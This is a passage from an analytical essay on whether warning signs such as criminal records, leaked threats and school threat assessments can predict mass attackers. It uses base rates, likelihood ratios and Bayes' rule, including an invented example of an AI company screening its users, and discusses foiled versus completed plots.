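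Chenery and colleagues carried out the first study in Huddersfield, in northern England, after Pease became irritated with able-bodied drivers who used disabled parking bays. In the second half of 1998, traffic wardens recorded 89 cars parked illegally in these bays and, for comparison, 89 cars parked legally nearby. The researchers looked up the cars and their registered keepers in police records.

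| What police records showed | Parked illegally | Parked legally |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for immediate police interest, such as a stolen car or a wanted keeper | 21% | 2% |
| Keeper has a criminal record | 33% | 3% |
| Car known or suspected to have been used in crime | 18% | 0% |

These differences are large, but the tenfold gap in the first row is very uncertain because 2% of 89 is only two cars. The registered keeper was also not necessarily the driver. One of the researchers' predictions failed. They expected the worst offenders to be drivers who took a disabled bay when a legal space was available, but police action was warranted for 22% of those cars, compared with five of the ten whose drivers would have had difficulty parking elsewhere.

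Roach's own study, Operation Visitor, took place at a young offenders' institution in Lancashire. In ten sweeps in 2004 and 2005, police searched 617 visitors, detected 58 offences and made 25 arrests. Most of the offences concerned driving or the condition of a vehicle, and 17 concerned drugs. Roach had full details for 45 of the visitors caught offending. Fifteen of them had a criminal record, and police considered seven of those still active. Officers caught one with drugs he intended to supply, and he went to prison for three years for burglary and drugs offences.

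No type of offence was a statistically significant indicator of a visitor's criminal history, which Roach attributes to the small numbers. He reports that visitors caught offending were significantly more likely than the rest to have a record, but he gives the share of all visitors with a record as 40% in one place and 10% in another, which makes the comparison hard to interpret. He also sampled 44 drivers whom police had told to produce their documents later. Eleven failed to comply fully, and only one of the eleven was a known offender.

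A much larger Australian study gives the idea modest support. In *The relationship between traffic and non-traffic offending in Western Australia*, Crosetta, House and colleagues (2021) examined 121,264 drivers who had committed a first serious traffic offence. They estimated that 22% had committed a non-traffic offence in the previous ten years, compared with about 18% of the state's population over a similar period. The true gap may be wider, because the population figure counts some repeat offenders more than once. Among drivers with no earlier non-traffic offence, 18% committed one in the next ten years, which is no higher than the population figure. A first serious traffic offence was therefore a better sign of past offending than of future offending, as one would expect if versatility were more common than escalation.

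The choice of trigger offence matters a great deal. Crosetta and colleagues found that more than half of the drivers whose first serious traffic offence was driving under the influence of drugs had committed a non-traffic offence in the previous ten years. Roach (2017), in *Self-selection Policing and the Disqualified Driver*, found that the overwhelming majority of 50 people caught driving while disqualified had convictions for other kinds of offence. This is not very surprising, since people have usually been in trouble before they lose their licences.

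Police forces have tried the method, but the published results are hard to judge. The University of Huddersfield's *Self-Selection Policing and identifying serious criminals* describes an operation in which officers stopped 36 vehicles for offences such as driving without a seat belt. They arrested five people, and two of the vehicles carried members of organised crime groups. The university says this was much better than earlier operations, but gives no figures for them. It also wrote the document to show that its research had influenced the police. Travelwest's *Intelligence-led traffic policing* describes a less selective operation against speeding, mobile phone and seat belt offences on the A23 road in 2008. In two weeks, officers made 17 arrests and issued 939 penalty notices, or about 55 notices for each arrest.

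Supporters of the method concede the main objection to it, that most of the people it picks out will not be serious offenders. Roach and Pease warn in their book that this is true of even the best trigger offence. Forensic Magazine's *Self Selection Policing Opportunities in the Pandemic* likewise accepts that the principle does not work in reverse, because people who do little bad things do not usually do big ones.

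The objection is much stronger for mass attacks. The serious offenders in these studies were mainly thieves, burglars and drug dealers. A traffic warden can come across several of them in a few months, but could work a whole career without ticketing a future mass attacker. The Secret Service's figures cannot show whether attackers are unusually likely to commit the trigger offences this method uses most, because the agency did not count minor traffic violations.

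The case for applying the method to terrorists rests largely on anecdote. Roach recalls that police stopped the Madrid bombers for a traffic offence while a bomb lay undetected in the boot of their car, and he concludes that self-selection can save lives. The story fits the opposite conclusion at least as well, since the stop didn't lead police to the bomb. Closer investigation may also fail. According to the U.S. Secret Service, law enforcement had already investigated a man for making terroristic statements before he killed 49 people at a nightclub in June 2016 in the name of the Islamic State. Even if researchers showed that most terrorists had criminal records, they would still have to compare terrorists with other men from the same neighbourhoods, many of whom may also have records.

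### A $57 fraud before a shooting

The Secret Service also describes an attack that followed a petty offence at the same place. In November 2020, a 23-year-old man used somebody else's account to order $57 worth of food from a fast-food restaurant. After the account's owner phoned the restaurant, employees used transaction records to identify the vehicle that had collected the order. They gave its licence plate to the police, who arrested the man that night. He posted $150 bail the next day.

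Three days after the fraud, he returned in a rental truck, dressed in military gear. He set fire to the truck, threw what appeared to be explosives into the outdoor eating area and opened fire inside the restaurant, killing two employees and injuring two other people.

The fraud gave the police the man's name, his vehicle and a link to the restaurant, but no reason to expect violence. The closer look that Roach and Pease recommend would have meant checking for warrants, earlier offences and weapons. None of these appears in the agency's account, nor does any threat to the staff. If he had already begun to gather equipment, a search of his home might have uncovered it, but police could hardly justify searching for weapons because he had stolen some burgers.

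It is also possible that he had no plan yet for the police to discover. The agency classes the arrest as related to the attack, and the restaurant's employees had just reported him. Their report may have given him his grievance, in which case the fraud started the quarrel. The best opportunity to intervene would then have been when he was released, when someone could have warned the staff and asked him how he felt about them. Even that would be a lot to expect after every minor fraud. Only two of the agency's 180 attackers were arrested in the week before they attacked.

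### How much does a record raise the risk?

The likelihood ratio measures how much more common a sign is among attackers than among comparable non-attackers. For records, it is the share of attackers who have one divided by the share of comparable men who have one, and it shows how far coincidence could explain the attackers' records. A ratio of 1 would mean that the sign carried no information.

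Almost all the attackers were men, so they should be compared with other men. *Demographic Patterns of Cumulative Arrest Prevalence by Ages 18 and 23* (Brame and colleagues, 2014) used a national survey that followed 7,335 young Americans from 1997 to 2008. By age 23, about 38% of white men and 49% of Black men had been arrested at least once, not counting minor traffic violations. If we take 40% as a round figure for comparable men, the likelihood ratio is 64 ÷ 40, or 1.6.

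Now suppose that the average risk of committing a mass attack among these men is one in a million. A man's record, or the lack of one, changes his risk as follows:

- With a record: 1 in a million × (64 ÷ 40) = 1.6 in a million
- Without a record: 1 in a million × (36 ÷ 60) = 0.6 in a million

A man with a record is nearly three times as likely to become an attacker as a man without one, but only one in 625,000 men with records would do so. Police who looked only at men with records would also miss the 36% of attackers who had none.

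The ratio of 1.6 is probably a little too high. If the comparison group had the same balance of Black and white men as the attackers, about 43% would have been arrested by age 23, and the ratio would fall to 1.5. The attackers were also 34 on average, and some men are first arrested between 23 and 34. But the Secret Service relied on public sources, which may have missed arrests that people would admit to in a survey.

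The ratio falls further when the attackers are compared with men in similar difficulties. The University at Albany's *Study Finds More Than Half of Unemployed Young Men Have Criminal Records* reports research by RAND, a policy institute, on men aged 30 to 38 who were unemployed in 2017. Most had been arrested at least once, and almost 40% had a conviction. The attackers' 64% is less than 1.3 times the share of these men who had been arrested. The Rockefeller figures on convictions are too incomplete to show which group had the higher rate, since the true share among those shooters could be as low as 30% or as high as 73%. Only about a third of those shooters were unemployed, so this is a harsh comparison, but it shows how much of the apparent signal may come from men's ordinary circumstances.

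The same research found that arrests were about a third more common among Black men than among white men at every age from 18 to 35. Anyone who treated an arrest record as a warning sign would therefore flag Black men more often and learn very little from it.

### Do domestic violence and recent threats reveal more?

A criminal record is a weak sign mainly because it is so common. Rarer kinds of misconduct might be stronger signs, depending on how rare they are among men who never attack anyone. The table below lists signs recorded by the Secret Service and how uncommon each would have to be among comparable men to have a likelihood ratio of 10.

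| Sign | Share of attackers | Highest share of comparable men for a ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Any criminal history | 64% | 6.4% |
| Threats to harm somebody | 42% | 4.2% |
| Domestic violence, whether or not charges followed | 41% | 4.1% |
| Arrest or charge for a violent offence | 38% | 3.8% |
| Any charge in the year before the attack | 19% | 1.9% |
| Charge for domestic violence | 16% | 1.6% |

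A criminal history clearly fails this test, because about 40% of comparable men have one. Domestic violence could have a higher ratio, but the figures for attackers are uncertain. The Secret Service found a history of it in 73 attackers (41%), while Schildkraut and colleagues could verify it for only 24% of the attackers they studied. If one in five comparable men had been violent at home, the ratio would be about 2 using the Secret Service's figure and 1.2 using Schildkraut and colleagues' figure.

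A fair comparison would also have to examine both groups equally closely, and nobody seeks out the former partners of ordinary men. Using police records for both groups would reduce this difference in scrutiny but would miss most cases. Only 28 of the 73 attackers with a history of domestic violence had faced charges for it, so searching for such charges would have missed 84% of all the attackers.

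A recent offence is probably more informative than an old one, because far fewer men are charged in any single year than are arrested over a lifetime. The details of a recent offence can be even more informative. In May 2017, a 26-year-old man drove onto a pavement at a busy landmark, killing one person and injuring 18. A week earlier, police had arrested him for grabbing a notary by the neck, pointing a kitchen knife at him and accusing the notary of stealing his identity. He pleaded guilty to harassment the next day, and the court fined and released him. His arrest revealed violence, a weapon and possibly a delusion, none of which was apparent in the $57 fraud, but it still gave no hint that he would attack a crowd of strangers.

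Threats have the advantage of being about violence to come, but their ratio depends on how many men make them and never attack anyone.

Even a ratio of 10 would raise a one-in-a-million risk only to one in 100,000. Combining several signs would raise it further, but simply multiplying their ratios would be a mistake. A single assault on a partner may give a man a history of domestic violence, a violent charge and a recent arrest, and counting these as three independent signs would greatly exaggerate the danger he poses to the public.

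## How many people show the same signs and never attack?

Nearly all the attackers studied by the U.S. Secret Service had gone through at least one serious strain in the five years before the attack, such as a break-up, a court case or money trouble. Investigating everyone with a similar history would mean investigating much of the country. The same problem affects more alarming signs. About half of mass attackers reveal violent intentions beforehand, but the share of people who reveal such intentions and then attack could be one in ten or one in a million. Researchers can't work out that share by studying only attackers.

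### Bayes' rule

It is easy to confuse two fractions here. Both have the number of attackers who showed the sign on top. To get the share of attackers who showed it, we divide by all attackers. To get the share of people with the sign who attack, we divide by everybody who showed it, including those who never hurt anyone. Bayes' rule turns the first fraction into the second:

P(A | S) = [P(S | A) × P(A)] ÷ [P(S | A) × P(A) + P(S | not A) × P(not A)]

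Here A means that a person is a would-be attacker, and S means that the person shows the sign. P(A) is the base rate, the share of would-be attackers in the whole population. P(S | A) is the sensitivity, the share of would-be attackers who show the sign, and P(S | not A) is the false positive rate, the share of other people who show it. The result, P(A | S), is the positive predictive value, the share of people with the sign who are would-be attackers. In a shorter form of the rule, the odds that someone is a would-be attacker after we see the sign equal the odds before we see it multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

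Studies of attackers measure sensitivity, the share of attackers who showed the signs beforehand. The Secret Service counted 180 attackers in five years, which gives a rough base rate of 36 a year, or about one for every seven million American adults. Estimating the false positive rate, the share of non-attackers who show the same signs, requires research on people who have not attacked anyone, and there is much less of that.

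### How many people think about shooting someone?

In 2025 the psychologist Brian Hicks and his colleague Mark Ilgen surveyed 7,034 American adults about thoughts of shooting other people. According to the University of Michigan's *Thoughts don’t kill people*, over 7% had had such thoughts at some time, equivalent to 19.4 million adults nationwide. About 8.7 million had had them in the past year. Fox 13's *About 19 million people in the US have thought about shooting someone* gives the wording for the past year as "seriously thought about shooting another person", so respondents were probably reporting more than flashes of temper.

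In *Millions of adults in the US have seriously considered shooting someone*, Petrova (2026) reports that roughly 4 million adults had told somebody about these thoughts, and that about 1.5 million had taken a gun to a particular place intending to shoot someone. On the path to intended violence, taking a gun there looks like one of the last steps before an attack. Yet for every American who commits a mass attack in a given year, about 40,000 have taken that step at some point in their lives.

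Most of the estimated 1.5 million people who had taken a gun somewhere to shoot someone probably never had a mass attack in mind. Among everyone who had thought about shooting someone, about half had imagined shooting an enemy and a quarter a stranger, a category that includes both people in a public place and someone they had quarrelled with. The 1.5 million estimate is also uncertain. It is based on about 8% of the 7.3% of respondents who reported such thoughts, or roughly 40 people before weighting, so a few who clicked the wrong box could inflate it considerably. But even if it were ten times too high, people who had taken a gun somewhere to shoot someone would still far outnumber mass attackers.

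The survey allows a rough estimate of how useful leakage is as a warning sign. One in five people who had ever thought of shooting someone told another person. If the same share of the 8.7 million who had that thought last year told someone within the year, about 1.8 million people did so, or 0.7% of adults. By comparison, if half of the 36 mass attackers in a year leak, that is 18 people.

- Likelihood ratio: 50% ÷ 0.7% = about 70
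- Share of those who told someone who become mass attackers that year: 18 ÷ 1.8 million = 1 in 100,000

A ratio of 70 is far above the 1.6 for a criminal record, but 99,999 out of 100,000 people who show this sign will still not commit a mass attack that year. The estimate also overstates how well the sign predicts an attack, because the 50% includes attackers who revealed any violent intention, while the 0.7% includes only people who spoke of shooting someone.

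### Threats in schools

Schools provide a better count of threats that somebody noticed. *School Threat Assessment in Florida* (Maeng, Cornell and colleagues, 2023) covers 23,135 threat assessments from the 2021–22 school year, in districts with about 90% of the state's public school pupils. Just under one pupil in a hundred had an assessment. School teams decided that 18% of cases involved no threat and another 64% were "transient", meaning the pupil had no serious intent. They classed 13.4% as serious, which usually meant a threat to fight, and 4.7% as very serious, meaning a threat to kill, rape or use a lethal weapon.

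That last group amounts to nearly 1,100 cases in one state in one year. The Rockefeller researchers counted 61 school shootings with multiple victims in the whole country over 26 years, or between two and three a year. Some of the 1,100 might have attacked if nobody had stepped in, but probably no more than a few would have become mass attackers.

Nobody can make the same comparison for the whole country because, as K-12 Dive reports, no government agency collects data on school shooting threats. State figures also depend on local practice. Texas Appleseed (2023), an advocacy group, cites state data showing 37,007 assessments in Texas in 2020–21, but the state barely checked that year whether districts reported them properly.

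### Comparing terrorists with ordinary adults

Research on terrorism has had the same gap. In *The Base Rate Study*, Clemmow, Schumann and colleagues (2020) cite a systematic review of 50 empirical articles on risk factors for violent extremism, only six of which used a control group. To fill the gap, they surveyed 2,108 adults in Britain, the United States and western Europe about supposed warning signs that researchers had looked for in the lives of 125 lone-actor terrorists.

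Clemmow and colleagues worried that people would not admit to the more sensitive items, so they tried an indirect method alongside direct questions. Respondents saw a list of statements and reported only how many were true of them. One group's list had an extra, sensitive statement, and the difference between the two groups' averages should have shown what share of people it applied to. The method failed, producing an estimate that −40% of people had been in contact with extremists online. The researchers therefore relied on the 706 people who had answered direct questions, some of whom may not have admitted to sensitive items.

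| Sign | Share of ordinary adults |
|---|---|
| Engaged with an extremist group's propaganda | 19.6% |
| Engaged with propaganda about lone-actor terrorists | 18.7% |
| Expressed a desire to hurt others | 12.8% |
| Interacted with extremists online | 10.9% |
| Searched online for extremist materials | 7.1% |
| Had access to a stockpile of weapons | 3.3% |

The terrorists were more likely to show most of these signs and to have convictions, a diagnosed mental disorder or a history of drug abuse. But Clemmow and colleagues concluded that no single factor easily separates the two groups. If we take the 12.8% who had expressed a desire to hurt others as the public's equivalent of leakage, the likelihood ratio for leakage drops from about 70 to about 4. The value of leakage as a sign therefore depends heavily on how specific the remark is.

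Interest in earlier attackers did not clearly distinguish the groups. The Secret Service advises public safety professionals to treat an unusual interest in past mass attackers as a cause for concern, and a fifth of the attackers it studied had an excessive or worrying interest in some violent topic. This advice is compatible with the finding if the emphasis is on "unusual", since many people who simply ask a chatbot about a terrorist's manifesto are harmless.

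The ordinary adults reported more broken promises, money problems and personal slights than were recorded for the terrorists. Clemmow and colleagues acknowledge that this may be an artefact of their methods. They asked the public directly but reconstructed the terrorists' lives from court papers and news reports, and journalists rarely record broken promises. The survey sample was also unrepresentative, with nobody over 50. It had slightly more women than men, whereas almost all the terrorists were men, so some of the signs that look distinctive of terrorists may just be more common among men.

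Comparing terrorists with more similar control groups also weakens some common explanations for terrorism. Clemmow and colleagues describe a study by Bartlett and Miller that found no difference between terrorists and non-violent radicals in alienation, experience of discrimination or religiosity. A systematic review, *Mental disorder, psychological problems and terrorist behaviour*, puts the lifetime rate of mental disorder among terrorists close to that of the general population, but higher among those who acted alone. Another, *Cognitive and behavioral radicalization*, puts the share of radicalised people who carry out violence at under 1%, so even a perfect test for radical beliefs would mostly identify people who never become violent.

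### A billion users and a hundred attackers

The numbers in this example are invented. An AI company has a billion users, of whom 100 are would-be mass attackers. It runs an automated screen that flags 50% of the would-be attackers (its sensitivity) and one in 10,000 harmless users (a false positive rate of 0.01%). Human reviewers then examine each flagged user and keep the flag on 80% of the would-be attackers and 1% of the harmless users.

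| Stage | Would-be attackers | Harmless users | Share who are would-be attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 100 | about 1 billion | 1 in 10 million |
| After the automated screen | 50 | about 100,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| After human review | 40 | about 1,000 | 1 in 26 |

These two steps raise the chance that a given person is an attacker about 400,000-fold, and police would welcome a list on which one person in 26 was a would-be mass murderer. Reviewing the flagged users would also be manageable. At ten minutes each, it would take about 17,000 hours, or a year's work for nine or ten people.

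A sceptic can reply that the process misses 60 of the 100 attackers and puts about 1,000 harmless people on the final list. The results are much worse for catastrophic attacks. If the billion users include one would-be catastrophic attacker instead of 100 mass attackers, the list will still contain about 1,000 harmless people, and there is only a 40% chance that it will include the attacker.

The assumed false positive rate of one harmless user in 10,000 is also very hard to meet. If users resembled the adults in Clemmow and colleagues' survey, flagging everyone who had searched for extremist materials would mean flagging 71 million people. The rate also applies to users, each of whom may send many messages. If a typical user sends 1,000 messages a year and errors fall at random, a screen can wrongly flag only one message in ten million without exceeding that rate. The real requirement is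 somewhat looser because some errors would fall repeatedly on the same person, such as a crime novelist who might set off the screen every day.

### What would improve the result?

One way is to look for rarer signs. In *Firearm exposure and threats among young adults in Texas*, a survey of people aged 18 to 22, only 1.2% had ever threatened someone with a gun. That is much rarer than an interest in propaganda, but a screen with a false positive rate of 1% would still flag ten million of a billion users. The same human review would leave about 100,000 harmless people flagged along with the 40 attackers, so a useful sign has to be even rarer.

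A stated plan that names a place might be rare enough among harmless users to be a useful screen. If only one harmless user in a million wrote one and meant it to sound real, the screen would flag about 1,000 harmless users before human review. But only 9% of the Secret Service's attackers had both threatened their eventual target and mentioned where they would strike, so the screen would flag at most about nine of the 100 attackers, and only if they told the AI system what they had told other people. Screening for rarer signs usually flags fewer harmless users but also misses more attackers.

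Signs can also be combined, but multiplying their likelihood ratios can be very misleading. Suppose that half of would-be attackers and 1% of harmless users praise past attackers, and that the same percentages describe fantasies of killing people. Each sign then has a likelihood ratio of 50. A person who showed both would have a ratio of 2,500 (50 × 50) only if the two signs were independent within each group.

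They are very unlikely to be independent. People who write horror fiction, or who belong to online groups where such talk is a running joke, may do both. Suppose that half of the harmless users who praise attackers also describe such fantasies, compared with 70% of the attackers who do so. The correct calculation multiplies the first ratio by how much the second sign adds once we already know about the first:

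Likelihood ratio for both signs = 50 × (70% ÷ 50%) = 70

So requiring the second sign raises the ratio from 50 to 70, not to 2,500. It also lowers the sensitivity, because only 35% of attackers show both signs.

Combinations of signs can still help. Clemmow and colleagues found that the terrorists had an average of 2.7 signs of exposure to extremism, compared with 0.7 among ordinary adults, though both groups varied widely. In *Risk of What and Why?*, Clemmow, Fowler and colleagues (2024) model risk factors as a network in which they influence each other, using data on 485 people in Channel, a British programme for people the authorities consider susceptible to violent extremism. If risk factors do influence each other, counting them as separate pieces of evidence makes little sense.

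The largest improvement comes from starting with a smaller group in which attackers are more common. The automated screen in the example has a likelihood ratio of 5,000. When it is applied to a billion users, of whom one in ten million is an attacker, one in 2,000 of the people it flags is an attacker. In a group where one person in 10,000 is an attacker, that share would rise to one in three, even before human review. People whom a friend, teacher or relative has already reported might form such a group.

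*BTAM*, a brief on behavioural threat assessment and management (Daviess, 2026), cites two large studies in which about 10% of assessed pupils went on to attempt violence. Smaller studies found shares of 2.5% and 17%. One of the two large studies, *Student attacks following a school threat assessment* (Kerere, Cornell and colleagues, 2025), examined 14,126 cases from Florida. About a third of the threats that teams had judged serious led to an attack, compared with fewer than a tenth of those judged transient.

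Nearly all of this violence was minor. Of the 14,365 Florida cases for which Maeng and colleagues knew the outcome, 843 ended in a physical attack, and 33 of those attacks broke a bone or put someone in hospital. Reports from people nearby are therefore quite good for finding pupils who will hit somebody, but finding a future mass attacker among the pupils reported is much harder. Florida and Texas together recorded about 60,000 assessments in a school year. Even if those pupils had included all the mass shooters in the whole country, who average two or three a year, only about one in 25,000 would have been a mass shooter.

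### Managing people without predicting

Threat assessors respond to these calculations by saying that they manage people who have caused concern and do not try to predict who will attack. The Secret Service says that threat assessment programmes are "not designed to predict who will become violent" and cautions that most people who show these behaviours "will not commit acts of targeted violence".

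On this view, flagging a person who never attacks anyone is not necessarily a false alarm. A pupil who threatens to stab a classmate may be a victim of bullying, and a man who talks about shooting his boss may be suicidal. Both need help whether or not they would have killed anyone. In *Why Our Schools Need Behavioral Threat Assessment*, Cornell (2025) describes a model in which the team takes protective action only if it judges a threat substantive, and tries to resolve the problem behind the threat. Hicks's survey also supports the reply, pointing out that most people who think about shooting someone never do it, but the few who do account for tens of thousands of injuries and deaths a year. A programme that reached those few would do a great deal of good even if it stopped no mass attacks.

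The reply is persuasive where the response is mild. In Florida, schools held conferences with parents in 45% of cases and referred a third of the pupils to mental health services. Police charged only 1.8% of pupils, and 90% returned to their original school. But schools also suspended 26% of the pupils from school, although their teams had found no serious threat in more than 80% of cases. The evidence on whether threat assessment reduces such punishment is mixed. Daviess cites a controlled comparison in which pupils were less likely to receive long suspensions at schools that used threat assessment, and a survey of 121 Californian high schools in which greater use made no difference to suspension rates. Cornell, who helped write the Florida study, developed the model that Florida adopted and discloses a financial interest in training people to use it.

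Assessors still make some predictions. When a team calls one threat transient and another substantive, it predicts which pupil is more likely to act and decides whom to watch. In 2013, a pupil at Arapahoe High School in Colorado killed another pupil and himself after a team had rated him a low-level risk. According to Daviess, the team had not considered all the available information or properly followed up its safety plan. Better management might have saved both lives, but the team's low rating was also a wrong prediction.

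Base rates make such errors common even when teams judge well. Of every 10,000 assessments in Florida, teams class about 6,400 as transient and 1,800 as substantive. At Daviess's rates, 7% or 8% of the transient cases and between a fifth and a third of the substantive ones would lead to an attempt at violence. That is roughly 500 attempts from each group, because the group that teams consider lower-risk is so much larger. Daviess concludes that teams correctly identified most of the pupils who went on to attempt violence as serious threats, but by this calculation the share appears closer to half.

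### When a machine makes the first selection

The assessors' reply depends partly on who raises the alarm. A sister who reports her brother has decided that his behaviour is bad enough to risk the relationship. She has filtered out a huge number of harmless remarks before an assessor hears any, which raises the starting probability in Bayes' rule that the person reported is dangerous. By contrast, the reviewer of the machine's flags in the example sees 2,000 harmless people for every attacker, and nobody who knows any of them has expressed concern.

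Human informants also make mistakes and have biases. Schools in Florida assessed 1.5% of Black pupils, 0.9% of white pupils and 0.6% of Hispanic pupils. They assessed pupils with disabilities at more than twice the expected rate. Nobody has shown how much of this reflects real differences in behaviour. A machine might treat people more evenly, but it could also reproduce these disparities, or flag people for dialect and dark humour that a friend would understand.

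The first selection is also a prediction, whatever happens later. Someone has to set the machine's threshold, and a lower threshold misses fewer attackers but flags more harmless people. Clemmow and colleagues suggest that statistical scoring may be most useful for this kind of sorting, when there are many cases and few people to examine them, and that it is unsuitable for some later stages. This seems a sensible division of labour for a company. But because screening involves prediction, the company cannot answer objections to its screen by saying that threat assessors do not predict.

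How much the reply helps the company depends on what the company does to the people it flags. If the chatbot only refuses a request or suggests a crisis line, the 100,000 harmless users lose very little, and some may benefit. If the company reads their conversations more closely, they lose privacy. Someone whose account is closed may lose work or a source of support, and a police visit can be frightening or even dangerous. A school team can talk to the pupil, parents and teachers before it decides anything, but a company usually can't make such enquiries, so it may have to choose between a very mild response and handing the problem to someone else.

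Preventing a catastrophic attack could justify many more false alarms than preventing a smaller one. In the example, the final list contains about 2,500 harmless people for every would-be catastrophic attacker the company can expect to find. If each check were discreet and took an hour, and checking reliably stopped an attack that would kill thousands, it would be worth the effort. The case for checking is much weaker if the checks do serious harm or rarely stop anyone.

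It also relies on a sensitivity that would be hard to verify. If one would-be catastrophic attacker appeared among the users each year, the company would expect to find one every two and a half years, and some of those it found would deny everything or turn out to have been fantasists. Reviewers would get almost no feedback on their decisions, and after a decade the company could still not know whether its screen caught half of would-be attackers or one in twenty.

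## When someone notices, is the attack prevented?

Many mass attackers alarmed somebody who told the police, and then attacked anyway. Other planned attacks never began because a classmate or a shop assistant reported the planner. Researchers can count these failures fairly well but have no good count of prevented attacks, so the chance that a noticed sign will stop an attack is uncertain. That chance appears to be much higher for teenagers who plan to attack a school than for adults who plan to attack somewhere else.

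### How often do people report what they notice?

The Rockefeller sample consists of 175 shooters with documented warning signs. Schildkraut and colleagues found that 150 of them had leaked their intentions and that observers had reported the leakage of 66. Reports reached law enforcement in 45 cases, a supervisor or administrator in 25, and an anonymous tip line in one. Police were therefore told of the leakage in 30% of the 150 cases.

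The FBI's study of 63 active shooters counted reports of any concerning behaviour, not just leakage, and found more reports. Somebody told the police in 41% of cases, according to ASIS International. In 83%, somebody spoke to the shooter directly, and in 54%, somebody noticed but did nothing. The percentages overlap because different people responded differently to the same shooter.

Both samples include only attacks that happened, which makes reporting look less useful than it is. When a report led police to a plotter in time, there was no attack to study, so all 45 perpetrators whose leakage reached law enforcement are people whom the report failed to stop. The single case involving a tip line is also not evidence against tip lines, because a tip line that worked perfectly would not appear in the data.

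In *Leveraging Social Networks to Prevent Mass Public Shootings*, Greene-Colozzi, Schildkraut and colleagues cite Secret Service research which found that in 23% of mass attacks in public places and 66% of attacks on schools, at least one person had seen warning signs and not reported them. The figure for schools may be higher because a pupil's threats reach more people, which makes it more likely that at least one of them says nothing. The difference therefore doesn't prove that pupils are less willing than adults to report warning signs.

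Prevention depends on whether at least one person speaks up. If five friends each had a one in three chance of reporting a threat and decided independently, the chance that at least one would report it would be 87%. But friends influence each other, so a whole group can stay silent. After the 2005 shooting at Red Lake High School in Minnesota, investigators found that nearly two dozen people had known of the plan and had not come forward.

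### Why people stay silent

Silva and Greene-Colozzi (2022), in *What We Know About Foiled and Failed Mass School Shootings*, give three reasons why people fail to report threats. Some people don't take the threat seriously, some don't want to make trouble for the person who made it, and some don't want the responsibility of reporting it.

It is often reasonable to doubt a threat, because very few people who talk about shooting someone go on to commit a mass attack. A friend who dismisses such talk will nearly always be right, and each harmless outburst makes the next easier to dismiss. Companies face the same doubt, as OpenAI did over a user's account before the 2026 shooting at Tumbler Ridge in Canada.

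Loyalty is a stronger obstacle when the likely response is harsh. A pupil who reports a friend may get him suspended or arrested and become known as a "snitch". These consequences are nearly certain, while an attack is very unlikely. Anonymous tip lines help protect the pupil who reports but not the friend, so a school that responds to most threats by offering help may hear about more of them.

People also leave reporting to each other. A teacher may assume that the parents know, and the parents may assume that the school is dealing with it. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, and it may help explain how two dozen people can know about a plan and none of them report it.

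In a study of the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, Greene-Colozzi and colleagues found that people were more likely to report direct threats and remarks about guns than hate speech, cryptic posts or admiration for violent men. Those priorities seem sensible because many harmless people post cryptic messages, but the researchers would like the public to report the vaguer signs too.

### What happened in foiled attacks

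Studies of foiled attacks, which someone stopped before anyone was hurt, fill part of the gap, but few such studies exist. *Averting Tragedy*, a comparison of foiled and completed mass public shootings, describes a small body of earlier research, much of it on schools.

The Secret Service's *Averting Targeted School Violence* (2021) examined 67 foiled plots against American schools between 2006 and 2018. Even in these cases, according to Greene-Colozzi and colleagues, 43% of observers took no action. So a plot can fail even when many of the people who know about it stay silent, as long as someone else speaks up.

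Silva and Greene-Colozzi used a wider list of 546 American mass shootings and plots between 2000 and 2019. In each, one or two offenders killed, tried to kill or intended to kill at least four people.

| Outcome | Schools | Other places |
|---|---|---|
| Foiled before the attack began | 94 | 48 |
| Failed: the attack began but hurt no victims | 16 | 17 |
| Attempted: at least one victim hurt, fewer than four killed | 52 | 228 |
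| Completed: at least four killed | 14 | 77 |
| Total | 176 | 370 |

Of the known plots against schools, 53% were foiled, compared with only 13% of those against other places. Part of this gap may come from publicity, because newspapers are more likely to report a plot against a school than a threat that an employer handled quietly. But schools are also unusually well placed to detect plots, because 73% of the offenders in the foiled and failed school attacks were current students, who spent their days among people who could overhear them and knew whom to tell.

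Leakage was the main reason that 72 of the 110 foiled or failed school attacks hurt nobody. In one case, students overheard a 13-year-old threatening to shoot pupils and staff. They told their teachers, and police who searched his home found a list of targets, a hand-drawn plan of the school, a rifle and 100 rounds of ammunition.

Another 19 attacks ended because someone noticed suspicious behaviour or planning materials. In one case, a drugstore clerk called the police after a 19-year-old brought in photographs of himself surrounded by guns to be developed. The police found a 19-minute recording about his plan to kill as many people as possible at a college the next day. The clerk was in a position more like an AI company's than a friend's, as a stranger who had seen one alarming thing at work. The report was useful because police could search the man's home and find much more.

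Plots with two participants rarely succeeded. They made up 27 of the 94 foiled school plots, but only one of the 52 attempted shootings and none of the 14 completed ones. Two people have to talk to each other to plan an attack, and someone may overhear them.

Older offenders were also less likely to be stopped. Their average age was 19 in the foiled school plots, 24 in the attempted shootings and 26 in the completed ones. Some of this difference could be because young people leak more. However, Silva and Greene-Colozzi's *Assessing leakage-based mass shooting prevention* (2024) compared foiled and completed mass shootings in which the offender had leaked, and the younger offenders were still more likely to be foiled. Their remarks may reach more people willing to report them, or more of the younger plotters might never have gone through with an attack.

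### What foiled plots can and can't show

A foiled plot enters these studies only after someone has discovered it, and plots are much easier to discover when the plotters talk. Suppose that 100 people plan attacks and half of them tell somebody. If police discover 30 of the 50 who talk and five of the 50 who don't, then 30 of the 35 foiled plotters (86%) will have talked, compared with half of all plotters. Leakage in foiled plots is therefore evidence of how plots come to light, but we can learn little from it about the plotters whom nobody discovers.

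Nobody can know how many of the foiled plots would have become attacks, either. A teenager with a hit list and a map may be weeks away from a shooting, or he may be acting out a fantasy that he would soon have dropped. Police and schools that stop a plot have some incentive to describe the danger as grave. On the other hand, the data omit successes that never came to the attention of the police or the press, such as a pupil who gave up the idea of an attack after talking to a counsellor.

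We can roughly estimate how much this matters by comparing the 142 foiled plots in Silva and Greene-Colozzi's data with the 45 perpetrators in the Rockefeller data who attacked after someone had reported their leakage to law enforcement.

| Share of foiled plots that would have become attacks | Attacks prevented | Attacks despite a report to police | Share prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 142 | 45 | 76% |
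| Half | 71 | 45 | 61% |
| One in four | 36 | 45 | 44% |
| One in ten | 14 | 45 | 24% |

This calculation is crude. The two studies define mass shootings differently and cover different years, and it assumes that reports to the police foiled all 142 plots, which probably overstates how well reporting works. The 45 is also a minimum, because some reports never reached the public record. Still, unless we take a very pessimistic or very optimistic view of the foiled plots, reporting a real attacker seems to fall somewhere between nearly useless and nearly always effective.

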